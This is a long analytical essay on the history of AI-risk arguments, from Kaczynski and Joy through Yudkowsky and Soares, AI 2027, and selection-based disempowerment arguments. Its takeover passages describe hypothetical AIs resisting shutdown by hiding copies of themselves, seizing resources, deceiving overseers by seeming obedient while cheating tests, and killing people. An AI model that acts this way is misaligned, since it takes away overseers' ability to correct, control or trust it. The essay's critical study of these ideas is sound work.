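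The American judge Richard Posner published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. In a passage quoted by Mises Daily, he worried that superintelligent robots might kill people, put them in zoos, or enslave them with mind-control technologies, as in the film *The Matrix*. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, an article from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, quotes him agreeing with Kurzweil that a computer that reached human intelligence would necessarily "roar past it". According to the article, Posner seems to have known Kurzweil's book but not the work of Joy, Moravec or Bostrom. This is inferred from what he left out, so it is weaker evidence than Bostrom's footnote.

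Joy's article helped to publicise the subject but did not become one of its standard texts. When Bostrom (2009) listed the serious literature on existential risk, he left out Joy and named Rees, Posner, an earlier book by the philosopher John Leslie, and his own 2002 paper.

Kurzweil's book also influenced Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded the company DeepMind. Legg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about human-level AI in about 2001, after reading the book. He credited its argument that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. This is good evidence that Kurzweil's forecast influenced Legg, but not that the passage by Kaczynski in the same book did.

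### Kaczynski cites Joy

In the foreword to his collected writings, Kaczynski later defended his claim that technological progress was leading to certain disaster. He wrote that this was "not an eccentric opinion", citing Joy, Rees and Posner as people who were frightened too. He pointed out that none of them was a radical, and that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason.

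Joy became alarmed after reading Kurzweil's book, in which a passage by Kaczynski disturbed him most, so his alarm is not fully independent support for Kaczynski's. Rees offers more independent support, since his concern grew out of his work on arms control. But all three men treated catastrophe as a risk that people could reduce, not as a certainty. Kaczynski conceded that he knew of no conventionally published writer who had explicitly called the collapse of technological society the only way out, and he attributed their silence to timidity.

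In the foreword, Kaczynski also credits Samuel Butler with having hinted in the 1860s at the idea that technology escapes human control. Kaczynski had therefore heard of Butler by the time he wrote the foreword, more than a decade after the manifesto, but he names none of Butler's works and does not say when he came across the idea.

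## AI safety researchers and the fiction they inherited, 2000 to 2026

While Bill Joy was publicising his fears, a few researchers began to study how AI might go wrong, and they soon found that science fiction hindered their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000, came to think that AI would probably exterminate humanity, but he has spent years trying to stop people from picturing the robot war of *The Terminator*.

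### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people responded with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first used the phrase in a 2003 talk.

Yudkowsky begins with the fact that stories have to entertain. He quotes Bostrom's remark that films don't show humankind going extinct suddenly, without warning and without being replaced, although this may be much more probable than human heroes repelling a robot invasion. Even if readers tried to allow for that bias, they would still face the problem that an author cannot say "I don't know." A forecaster can list several outcomes and give each a probability. Yudkowsky imagines a novelist trying this, with a hero who carries a titanium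 sword (30 percent), a crowbar (20 percent) or a black disc (45 percent) aboard an alien spacecraft. Real novelists choose one and add more details, and readers then treat a string of guesses as a single idea.

His main argument is about how a possibility gets attention. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left, so picking out one future from 2^100 takes 100 bits. Somebody with good reason to ask whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, would already have about 98 of those bits, which leaves only four candidates. Somebody who asks because they saw the film hasn't gathered that evidence. The numbers are only illustrative, but he is right that most of the effort goes into finding the few possibilities worth checking.

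A vivid story also affects which questions people ask. Those who start with *The Matrix* think of robot armies and wonder who will win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible, or how much depends on how people build the first ones.

Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat *The Terminator* as a historical precedent, objecting to building a very smart AI on the grounds that this led to nuclear war in the film. He does not think they believe the film is true, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

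The psychological part of the essay relies on anecdotes and on priming experiments, in which a briefly glimpsed word changes people's later judgments. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the most striking priming results. The logical part doesn't depend on those results, but it may underrate stories. A story can't show that something is likely, but it can draw attention to a mechanism that readers can then check. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* defends the film this way, arguing that the important thing about Skynet is its nuclear strike, which doesn't require a robot body.

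### Harm without hatred

Bostrom set out an alternative to the robot war in a 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought it to a wide readership. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave the bluntest current version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who makes tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who does not stop because cubes are boring. An AI could do the same calculations just to get more cubes. It might pass any exam in ethics without acting on what it knew.
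2. Most goals make the same few things useful. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them need fuel. An AI cannot make cubes if somebody switches it off, and it can make more of them with more energy, materials and computers. It also has a reason to stop people from building a rival, as the two writers add in *Instrumental Convergence*.
3. People use the same energy and materials, and they can switch machines off. An AI far more capable than people would therefore gain by taking the resources and removing the threat.
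4. None of this requires hatred. In a line quoted in *But why would the AI kill us*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you," but can use your atoms for something else. He has also compared people to ants on a building site, in an interview quoted by Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* The builders only want a skyscraper.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to foresee that people might switch it off and to hide copies of itself before anyone is worried, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. They have met people who fear that an AI would persuade humanity to stop having children and die out over a century, much as humanity is dying out in *R.U.R.* before the revolt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to act faster, because a plan that takes a hundred years has more chances to go wrong than one that takes a week.

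| | *R.U.R.* (1920) | Kaczynski's manifesto (1995) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred and a wish to rule, in Robots that Gall altered | No hostile motive in the machines; people want better decisions | Indifference; people are in the way of another goal |
| Speed | Births stop over some years, then a revolt kills nearly everyone within a year | Gradual, one decision at a time | As fast as the AI can safely manage |
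| Actor | Robots that people have armed | People who hand over decisions, or a tiny elite that keeps control | One superintelligent AI, or several in league |
| Point of no return | Robots hold the guns, ships and telegraphs | People depend on the machines too much to switch them off | The AI has copies and supplies that people cannot reach |

Critics have found gaps in this argument. The first step shows only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people go from claiming that a clever AI could have almost any goal to claiming that we should expect almost no connection between intelligence and motives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. For that, they rely on the separate claim that current training methods tend to produce strange, unintended goals.

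In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the second step. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore seek it, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first.

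Thorstad also examines an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), in which somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old plot in which a machine takes an order too literally, as the golem did in Pearl's kitchen. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect an AI to know exactly what people mean and to want something else, and such an AI could give the same answer.

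Other researchers have tried to prove the second step mathematically. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses at length, works by counting goals. In a simple case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and reach any of three others. Each way of distributing four different values among the four states counts as a goal. Shutdown gets the highest value in only a quarter of these goals, so most of them favour staying on.

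Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most goals now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would enter it, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead notice that its states are much alike, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. He adds that developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. As an example, he says he could easily have become a slightly different person, but not one who enjoys robbing old ladies, even though there are many ways to harm them.

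This reply is convincing against the theorem, but it leaves open how reliably training gives an AI the goals its developers want. Lawfare's review says the 2025 book fails to settle that question, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

### The stories they kept

These researchers abandoned the robot war scenario but kept telling stories. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build their nests. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg.

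Russell makes more use of older fiction. In *Human Compatible* he quotes Turing's remark about *Erewhon* and describes the Erewhonian war over machines. He uses Forster's "The Machine Stops" to illustrate how people might forget how to run their own civilisation, and he quotes Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. His cancer example has much the same plot as "The Monkey's Paw," which Wiener had retold. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's rule, because Russell uses the stories to illustrate dangers he argues for on other grounds.

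The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also tells a story about how disaster might happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls it a "specific sci-fi story" with suitable caveats. In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares says that he enjoyed Vinge's novels but was never much of a film-goer, and that Vinge came to a meeting on AI alignment in 2015. The interview shows that Soares read some science fiction, but not that he got his argument from it.

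The most elaborate story is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. As *AI 2027 as sci fi* summarises it, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and builds Agent-4, an AI that plans to take over the world. A leak exposes the plan, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and builds a superintelligence that serves American interests. In the other, it presses on, and the American and Chinese AIs create a joint successor that secretly serves their own aims. People grow very rich until mid-2030, when the successor kills them with biological weapons because they are in its way.

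In a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo said that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas in *AI 2027* he was trying to guess what would really happen. About five people worked on the scenario for more than half a year. They wrote one period at a time, stopped to play war games when events became strange, and took comments from more than a hundred people.

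One of the games produced an idea that nobody on the team had considered, that advanced AI might design a reliable lie detector. Two governments could use it to check that each was keeping a treaty. A president could also use it to test officials for loyalty, which in the game led to a coup and a countercoup. Here, making up a story helped people think of new possibilities, although Yudkowsky had feared that stories would keep people from thinking of them.

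His 2007 essay still applies to the published scenario. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, though Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess. He also says this exact scenario is extremely unlikely to happen, and he hoped rival scenarios would stop readers from feeling certain about his. A contest for them drew about 15 entries, most of them poor, so readers mostly have one vivid story. *AI 2027 as sci fi* finds ancient plots in it, including a treacherous adviser in one ending and an obliging genie in the other.

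### "Just science fiction"

The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction." The comparison was meant as a description, but others have used it as an objection. Many did so in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

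The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made it harder to deal with real harms. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) agrees in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and makes the case more fully in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which traces the story from *Frankenstein* and *Erewhon* through *R.U.R.* to Skynet. He thinks the AI industry has exploited this history to set the terms of debate, and that interviewers are too impressed by anyone who works in AI. According to Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the takeover scenario is familiar because it is "a persistent trope of science fiction."

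Academics have made similar arguments. Schmer-Galunder's (2026) anthropological study in *Culture in the Code* treats the idea that AI will either save or kill us all as an origin myth of Silicon Valley. The study traces the myth back to the Greek bronze giant Talos and argues that it makes other ways of thinking about technology hard to imagine. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls existential risk a "wishful worry," an imagined threat that overshadows present problems.

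The charge that fear of AI comes from fiction may be more common in print than in conversation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down people's opinions about AI risk into chains of argument and found only two chains, from two speakers, that blamed the fear on fiction and culture.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?* that a topic's popularity in fiction tells us very little either way. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, *The World Set Free*, but got the details wrong, imagining bombs that burned for days. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to take such weapons seriously. If Roosevelt had known the idea from Wells, he might have wrongly dismissed it as science fiction.

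The example is even stronger than they suggest, because Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. So a true and important warning can come from somebody who met the idea in a story. But this is one carefully chosen success, and writers have also predicted many inventions that never arrived.

A recent exchange about AI did not rely on fiction at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander answered that he had predicted in 2022 that larger language models would stop making the simple arithmetic mistakes that earlier models made. They did, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is strong evidence that AI keeps getting more capable, but it does not show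 what goals a more capable AI would have.

### When origin counts as evidence

An idea's origin can weaken a reason for believing it, though it cannot make the idea false. If somebody fears AI because of films, and would fear it just as much if it were harmless, their fear is not evidence that AI is dangerous. This matters when the public has to rely on somebody's word. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Nobody can measure that probability, so the estimate depends partly on judgment, which a lifetime of stories might affect. Ball is right that interviewers should have asked where the estimate came from. The four-step argument doesn't require the same trust, because readers can check each step themselves.

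An idea's origin in fiction is also a reason for suspicion when people keep parts of the story that their argument does not need. Yudkowsky and Soares have dropped the hatred, the metal bodies and the long war that humans might win, but kept the moment when the machine turns on everyone at once, which makes good drama. They justify keeping it by arguing that an AI that revealed its plans too early would lose. That reason applies only if a single AI, or a coalition, can become strong enough in secret, and researchers who study gradual disempowerment think people could lose control without a sudden attack.

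Schmer-Galunder says that optimists and pessimists about AI inherited the same fiction, which includes helpful machines such as C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Data in *Star Trek* as well as HAL and the Terminator. If that inheritance discredits the fear of extinction, it discredits the hope of salvation just as much. Persuasion's critic suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and says the new version sounds much more plausible. Perhaps it does, but people have also grown up with stories about machines that save humanity.

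The record of similar warnings is a better reason for doubt. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions that nuclear war, pollution or overpopulation would destroy civilisation, none of which has come true, though it grants that each prediction needs its own assessment. The record justifies some initial scepticism, but it is biased, since nobody would be left to write about a correct prediction of extinction. As Brown and Duguid said of Malthus, a warning may also help prevent what it predicts.

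The most serious complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who accuse Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* of telling stories that no evidence could refute. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint has some force. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then good behaviour by today's systems does little to reassure anyone who accepts the theory. Its defenders need to say what else would make them less worried, such as a reliable way to read an AI's goals directly.

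*AI 2027* does better here because it gives dates. In November, Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027, the *AI 2027* authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. That was their guess for when AI would match people at almost everything, not for the killings, which the scenario puts in 2030. Their median dates for such AI were later than 2027. Kokotajlo has said he expects to have got some things right and some wrong by then, and that many people will criticise him for his mistakes.

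## The argument that competition will remove humans, 2011 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI, or a few working together, to attack people. Others argue that competition will remove people without an attack. Firms, armies and states that rely on people would fall behind those that rely on machines, until nothing powerful had a reason to keep people around. Kaczynski worked out a version of this argument in prison, and AI researchers have since published their own.

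### Self-propagating systems

Paragraph 173 of the manifesto described a drift into dependence on machines but gave no strong reason why it had to continue. Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, looked for the reason in natural selection. He defined a self-propagating system as anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing larger or more powerful or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Animals, wolf packs, nations, corporations, labour unions and political parties all qualify, whether or not they intend to propagate themselves.

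His argument runs as follows:

1. The systems best suited to survive and spread tend to do so. Kaczynski admits that this is a tautology.
2. Selection works over particular periods. A system that would do best over two hundred years never gets the chance if its rivals destroy it in the first five.
3. Competition therefore favours systems that pursue short-term advantage with little regard for the long term.
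4. Systems also come to depend on present conditions, because any that prepare for a collapse spend resources that their rivals put into competing.
5. Fast transport and communication let a few systems span the globe. Armed with modern technology, they will compete until they wreck the conditions they all depend on.

He illustrates the third step with small rival kingdoms in a forest. Those that clear the most land grow the most food and raise the largest armies. A kingdom that spares its trees loses to its neighbours, so reckless kingdoms take over the region, and deforestation then ruins them all.

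Kaczynski expected the real contest to leave little alive except perhaps bacteria and algae, whereas industrial society survives in the manifesto's forecast.

Kaczynski concedes that he can't prove his propositions and finds them only "intuitively plausible". As a real case like the forest kingdoms, he cites the ancient Maya, described in Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. The same book describes Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted logging from the seventeenth century and saved their forests. They had already beaten their rivals and largely closed the country to foreigners, so they could spare trees without losing wars. This supports Kaczynski's view that competition makes restraint difficult. But the Tokugawa peace lasted about 250 years, which counts against his further claim that peace under a single winner would be unstable.

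He also considers the objection that the cells of an animal's body cooperate, so the parts of a world system might too. He answers that evolution needed many millions of trials to produce such bodies, while there will be only dozens or hundreds of global systems, and a few failures could bring down everything. That is a good reason not to rely on trial and error, but people can also design institutions deliberately. He rules this out too quickly, on the grounds that complex systems are unpredictable.

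### People as an expense

In *The techies' wet-dreams*, a passage from his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2016) applied the theory to Kurzweil and others who hoped to live forever. He argued that systems look after people only as far as it benefits the systems. To survive, people would have to provide more benefit for their upkeep than any machine that could replace them. Humans need food, clothing, housing, schooling, entertainment, discipline and medical care, and they spend much of their time asleep, whereas machines stop only occasionally for repairs.

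Kaczynski now offered an explanation, missing from the manifesto, of why rich countries support pensioners who do no work. He argued that governments and companies still need most people, who feel compassion for the old and disabled and would bitterly resent a system that planned to throw them "on the trash-heap" in their turn. Once nobody is useful, he thought, neither their compassion nor their resentment will matter, and selection will favour systems that get rid of people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion.

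This argument is much better than the manifesto's account of the elite, because it explains why organisations treat people kindly now and predicts when they will stop. But as long as people hold the important posts, their affection for other people will influence decisions whether or not it helps the organisation. Kaczynski's argument therefore works only if machines have taken over the decisions or competition is so fierce that kinder organisations fail. As evidence that the kindness was already ending, he cited news reports about pension cuts and poverty in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. When American household incomes later rose, he attributed the rise to the economic cycle, which could equally explain the earlier fall.

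Kaczynski had little doubt that people could eventually build machines with greater general intelligence than their own. But he seriously doubted that the leading systems would "ever have any need for strong AI", so they might never pay for it. His argument required only that machines make better technical decisions than people. They would not need to understand art or show tact, since those skills would be useless once people were gone.

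The doubt now looks mistaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the largest American technology companies and the Chinese state putting vast resources into AI, partly for military advantage. This does not weaken Kaczynski's main argument, since machines with general abilities could replace people in more roles than specialised machines could.

### Selection among AIs

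Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AIs themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He argues that AIs meet all three, because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works best.

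Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will generally do better. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Leaders may take such risks knowingly. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they give their weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if they do not.

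His definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover an AI that does a job well and leaves a worker unemployed. It would also cover the power loom, which put weavers out of work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AIs will spread, but harder to show that they will be as dangerous as the word suggests.

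### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that does not depend on AIs being selfish. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Ideologies that ruined their believers tended to die out with them.

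If AI replaced people in all these roles, the protections would disappear, even if nobody planned it and each AI did what its users asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, much as Hans Moravec forecast in 1999. The paper compares people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

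A government could try to correct the economy by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. But if the state lived on those taxes, citizens would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people.

### Whether the researchers got it from Kaczynski

The three arguments are alike in outline but differ on important premises:

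| | Kaczynski | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | Organisations, and any machines that succeed them | AIs, and the firms and armies that use them | Firms, states and cultural ideas |
| Why restraint loses | Rivals that ignore the long term win first | AIs with fewer scruples achieve more | Firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind |
| Why people are safe for now | Systems need most people's work | AIs cannot yet do without people | Societies need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers |
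| Whether AIs must be selfish | No | Yes, in behaviour if not intent | No |
| Outcome | Systems discard people, and their competition devastates the Earth | Humans become a displaced, second-class species | Humans permanently lose influence and may die out |

Hendrycks lists 87 references, none of them to Kaczynski, Joy, Kurzweil or Butler. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't cite any of the four either. It does cite Hendrycks, along with economists and historians of the state. It also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper, but for a passage about evolution eroding human values, not for its note on Joy's article.

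Academics may be reluctant to cite Kaczynski because he was a murderer, so missing references are weaker evidence here than usual. Still, anyone who knows some biology and economics could arrive at this argument, and the records show only that later versions resemble his. The only documented borrowing is by Kaczynski himself, who in 2011 cited Joy on machines and organisms that copy themselves. He also argued with Kurzweil about why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. Kaczynski thought that such civilisations had destroyed themselves by the process he was describing.

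### Tame machines

*The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes Butler's letter of 1863 as an early forecast that machines would rule. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but call these a bare minimum. Farm animals also evolve under selection, and breeders have made them docile. AI developers can foresee some of the effects of their changes, borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems at once. Even fierce market competition could therefore select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks only about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they think could be very dangerous.

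*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) builds on this reply. It argues that developers select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive and even sycophantic, and that the real danger is flattery that reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs.

Hendrycks had anticipated much of this objection. He argued that companies under pressure select AIs for whatever traits keep the company competitive, and that an AI may only appear obedient. Volkswagen's cars similarly appeared to meet emissions rules because the company had installed software that reduced emissions during regulators' tests. Hendrycks's reply is strongest where customers cannot easily check what they are buying, since they would otherwise have reason to reject an AI that cheats its owner.

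Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish AIs whose reproduction humans control from AIs that evolve in the open without control. Boudry thinks the second kind is further off than they suggest.

These replies do not answer Kaczynski's argument or that of Kulveit and colleagues, because both arguments apply even to machines under full human control, like the tractors that replaced horses.

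### Two groups of firms

A made-up example, offered as an illustration and not a forecast, helps to show what competition can do by itself. Two groups of firms start out the same size. The first spends nothing on human upkeep and grows at 5 percent a year. The second supports people and grows at 3 percent. After *t* years, the second group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.05 / 1.03)^*t*).

The share falls from 50 percent to about 28 percent after 50 years and 13 percent after 100.

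The second group never shrinks, however. After a century it is 19 times its original size, and the people it supports could be far richer than at the start. Their disempowerment is relative, and it becomes absolute only if the groups compete for something scarce, such as land or energy, and the richer group can outbid the other.

The example also assumes that keeping people reduces the second group's growth by two percentage points every year. If their upkeep is instead a fixed annual sum, equal to 2 percent of the group's original size, it soon becomes small relative to the firms, and the group's share levels off at 37.5 percent. For competition to remove people, the cost of keeping them must therefore rise roughly in line with the economy. It might, if land and energy become more expensive, if people expect ever better lives, or if waiting for human decisions slows everything down. Kaczynski's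 list of human needs does not establish any of these.

### Rules, owners and voters

If a rule made every competitor pay for human upkeep, both groups would grow at 3 percent and each would keep half. If a tax only cut the first group's growth to 4 percent, the second group's share would still take about 100 years to fall to 28 percent, instead of 50.

Kaczynski thought such rules would fail because the organisations best at deflecting public resistance gain the most power. They use advertising and public relations, and people need the jobs they provide. He wrote that campaigns to save energy "accomplish nothing whatever". But under a 1987 treaty, governments have ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was an easier case because manufacturers had substitutes to sell, whereas giving up AI workers could cost firms much more.

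Ownership matters too, because a firm without human workers can still have human shareholders. If people owned the first group, its growth would make them richer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through legal companies with human owners. It considers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment and replies that the returns from automation must go somewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power, since England's landed aristocrats lost theirs to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This was partly because the aristocrats owned land instead of factories, a problem people could avoid by investing in a broad fund. A harder problem is that most people own few shares, and that property keeps its value only while courts and police protect it.

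Voters could offset this by taxing and redistributing the gains. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges taxing AI now, before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings and says that most people in such oil states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers share much of the wealth but little power. A tax on AI could also create the problem it is meant to solve, by making governments depend on revenue from AI instead of from their citizens' work. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, suggests that strong political rights can survive such revenue if they come first.

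Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out protest, political movements and conflict, which could slow or reverse the process. He adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and AI policing to make protest less effective. These are reasons to think resistance would get harder with time, but it could still start.

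Some people may not want to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against AIs alone. If the humans in those teams have let the AI's values replace their own, and the teams still win, important work will gradually reflect less of what people value, even though people are nominally still doing it.

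*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not by itself prove either condition.

### Agreement between states

A national law binds only one country's firms. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Kaczynski thought international agreement was hopeless because the great powers had failed to abolish nuclear weapons or limit carbon emissions. Yet rival states can evidently accept a good deal of restraint without giving up nuclear weapons, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

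*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. Doing so would be in each country's own interest, because a rival whose officers can refuse an order is less likely to start a war by accident. Compliance would be difficult to check, though, because while inspectors can count missiles, an army could change its command software overnight.

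Kaczynski's theory counts against his own remedy, the destruction of industrial society, because natural selection would continue after the collapse. Any group that kept or rebuilt its industry would have the same advantage over its neighbours as the kingdoms that cut down their trees. He had acknowledged in the manifesto that industry might return, but left that problem to people living centuries later.

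The researchers want to keep the technology but reduce the competition. Hendrycks recommends safety research, no legal rights for AIs for several decades, and cooperation between companies and between states on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AIs make, restricting what AIs may own, and giving people faster and more representative ways to govern. They regard limits on AI as mostly stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

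Their remedies would need action in many countries at once, as would the collapse of industrial society that Kaczynski wanted. But a few states could begin a treaty and amend it if it worked badly, while nobody could undo a collapse.

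## Measured effects of the stories on people and on AI models

Many people who write about AI assume that stories about hostile machines have effects. Gary Marcus and Philip Ball think they draw attention away from real harms, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they lead people to ask the wrong questions. The experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular culture polarises opinion and keeps the public from understanding what AI can currently do. These are opinions, and the experts had not measured any such effect. More recently, some AI researchers have worried that the stories also affect AI models, because language models learn from a large part of everything people have written.

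Researchers have now tested several of these claims. The tests on people are harder to interpret than those on language models, because almost every adult has already heard of *The Terminator*. A researcher can train two nearly identical language models, one on data that mentions HAL and one on data that doesn't.

### Hopes and fears in Britain

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, went through 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for an article published in 2019. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

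| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's humanity |
| A life free of work | Becoming useless |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines that turn on their owners |

The pairs fit the older stories well. For example, Domin's plan to free everyone from work makes people superfluous, and Forster's Vashti has every comfort but little wish to see her son in person.

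Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then described all eight scenarios to just over 1,000 British adults in a nationally representative survey, also published in 2019. Only two scenarios, AI making life easier and AI extending life, excited people more than they worried them. When asked what AI was, 42 percent gave a plausible definition and 25 percent thought it meant robots.

So people share the fears in the stories, at least when somebody describes those fears. But the research did not compare people who knew the stories with people who did not, so the stories may not be the cause. Writers may choose these subjects because readers already fear them.

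### Killer robots and science fiction fans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human making the decision, call them "killer robots". The campaigners' opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. In a study published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the phrase increased opposition to the weapons. As they explain in Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and half answered afterwards.

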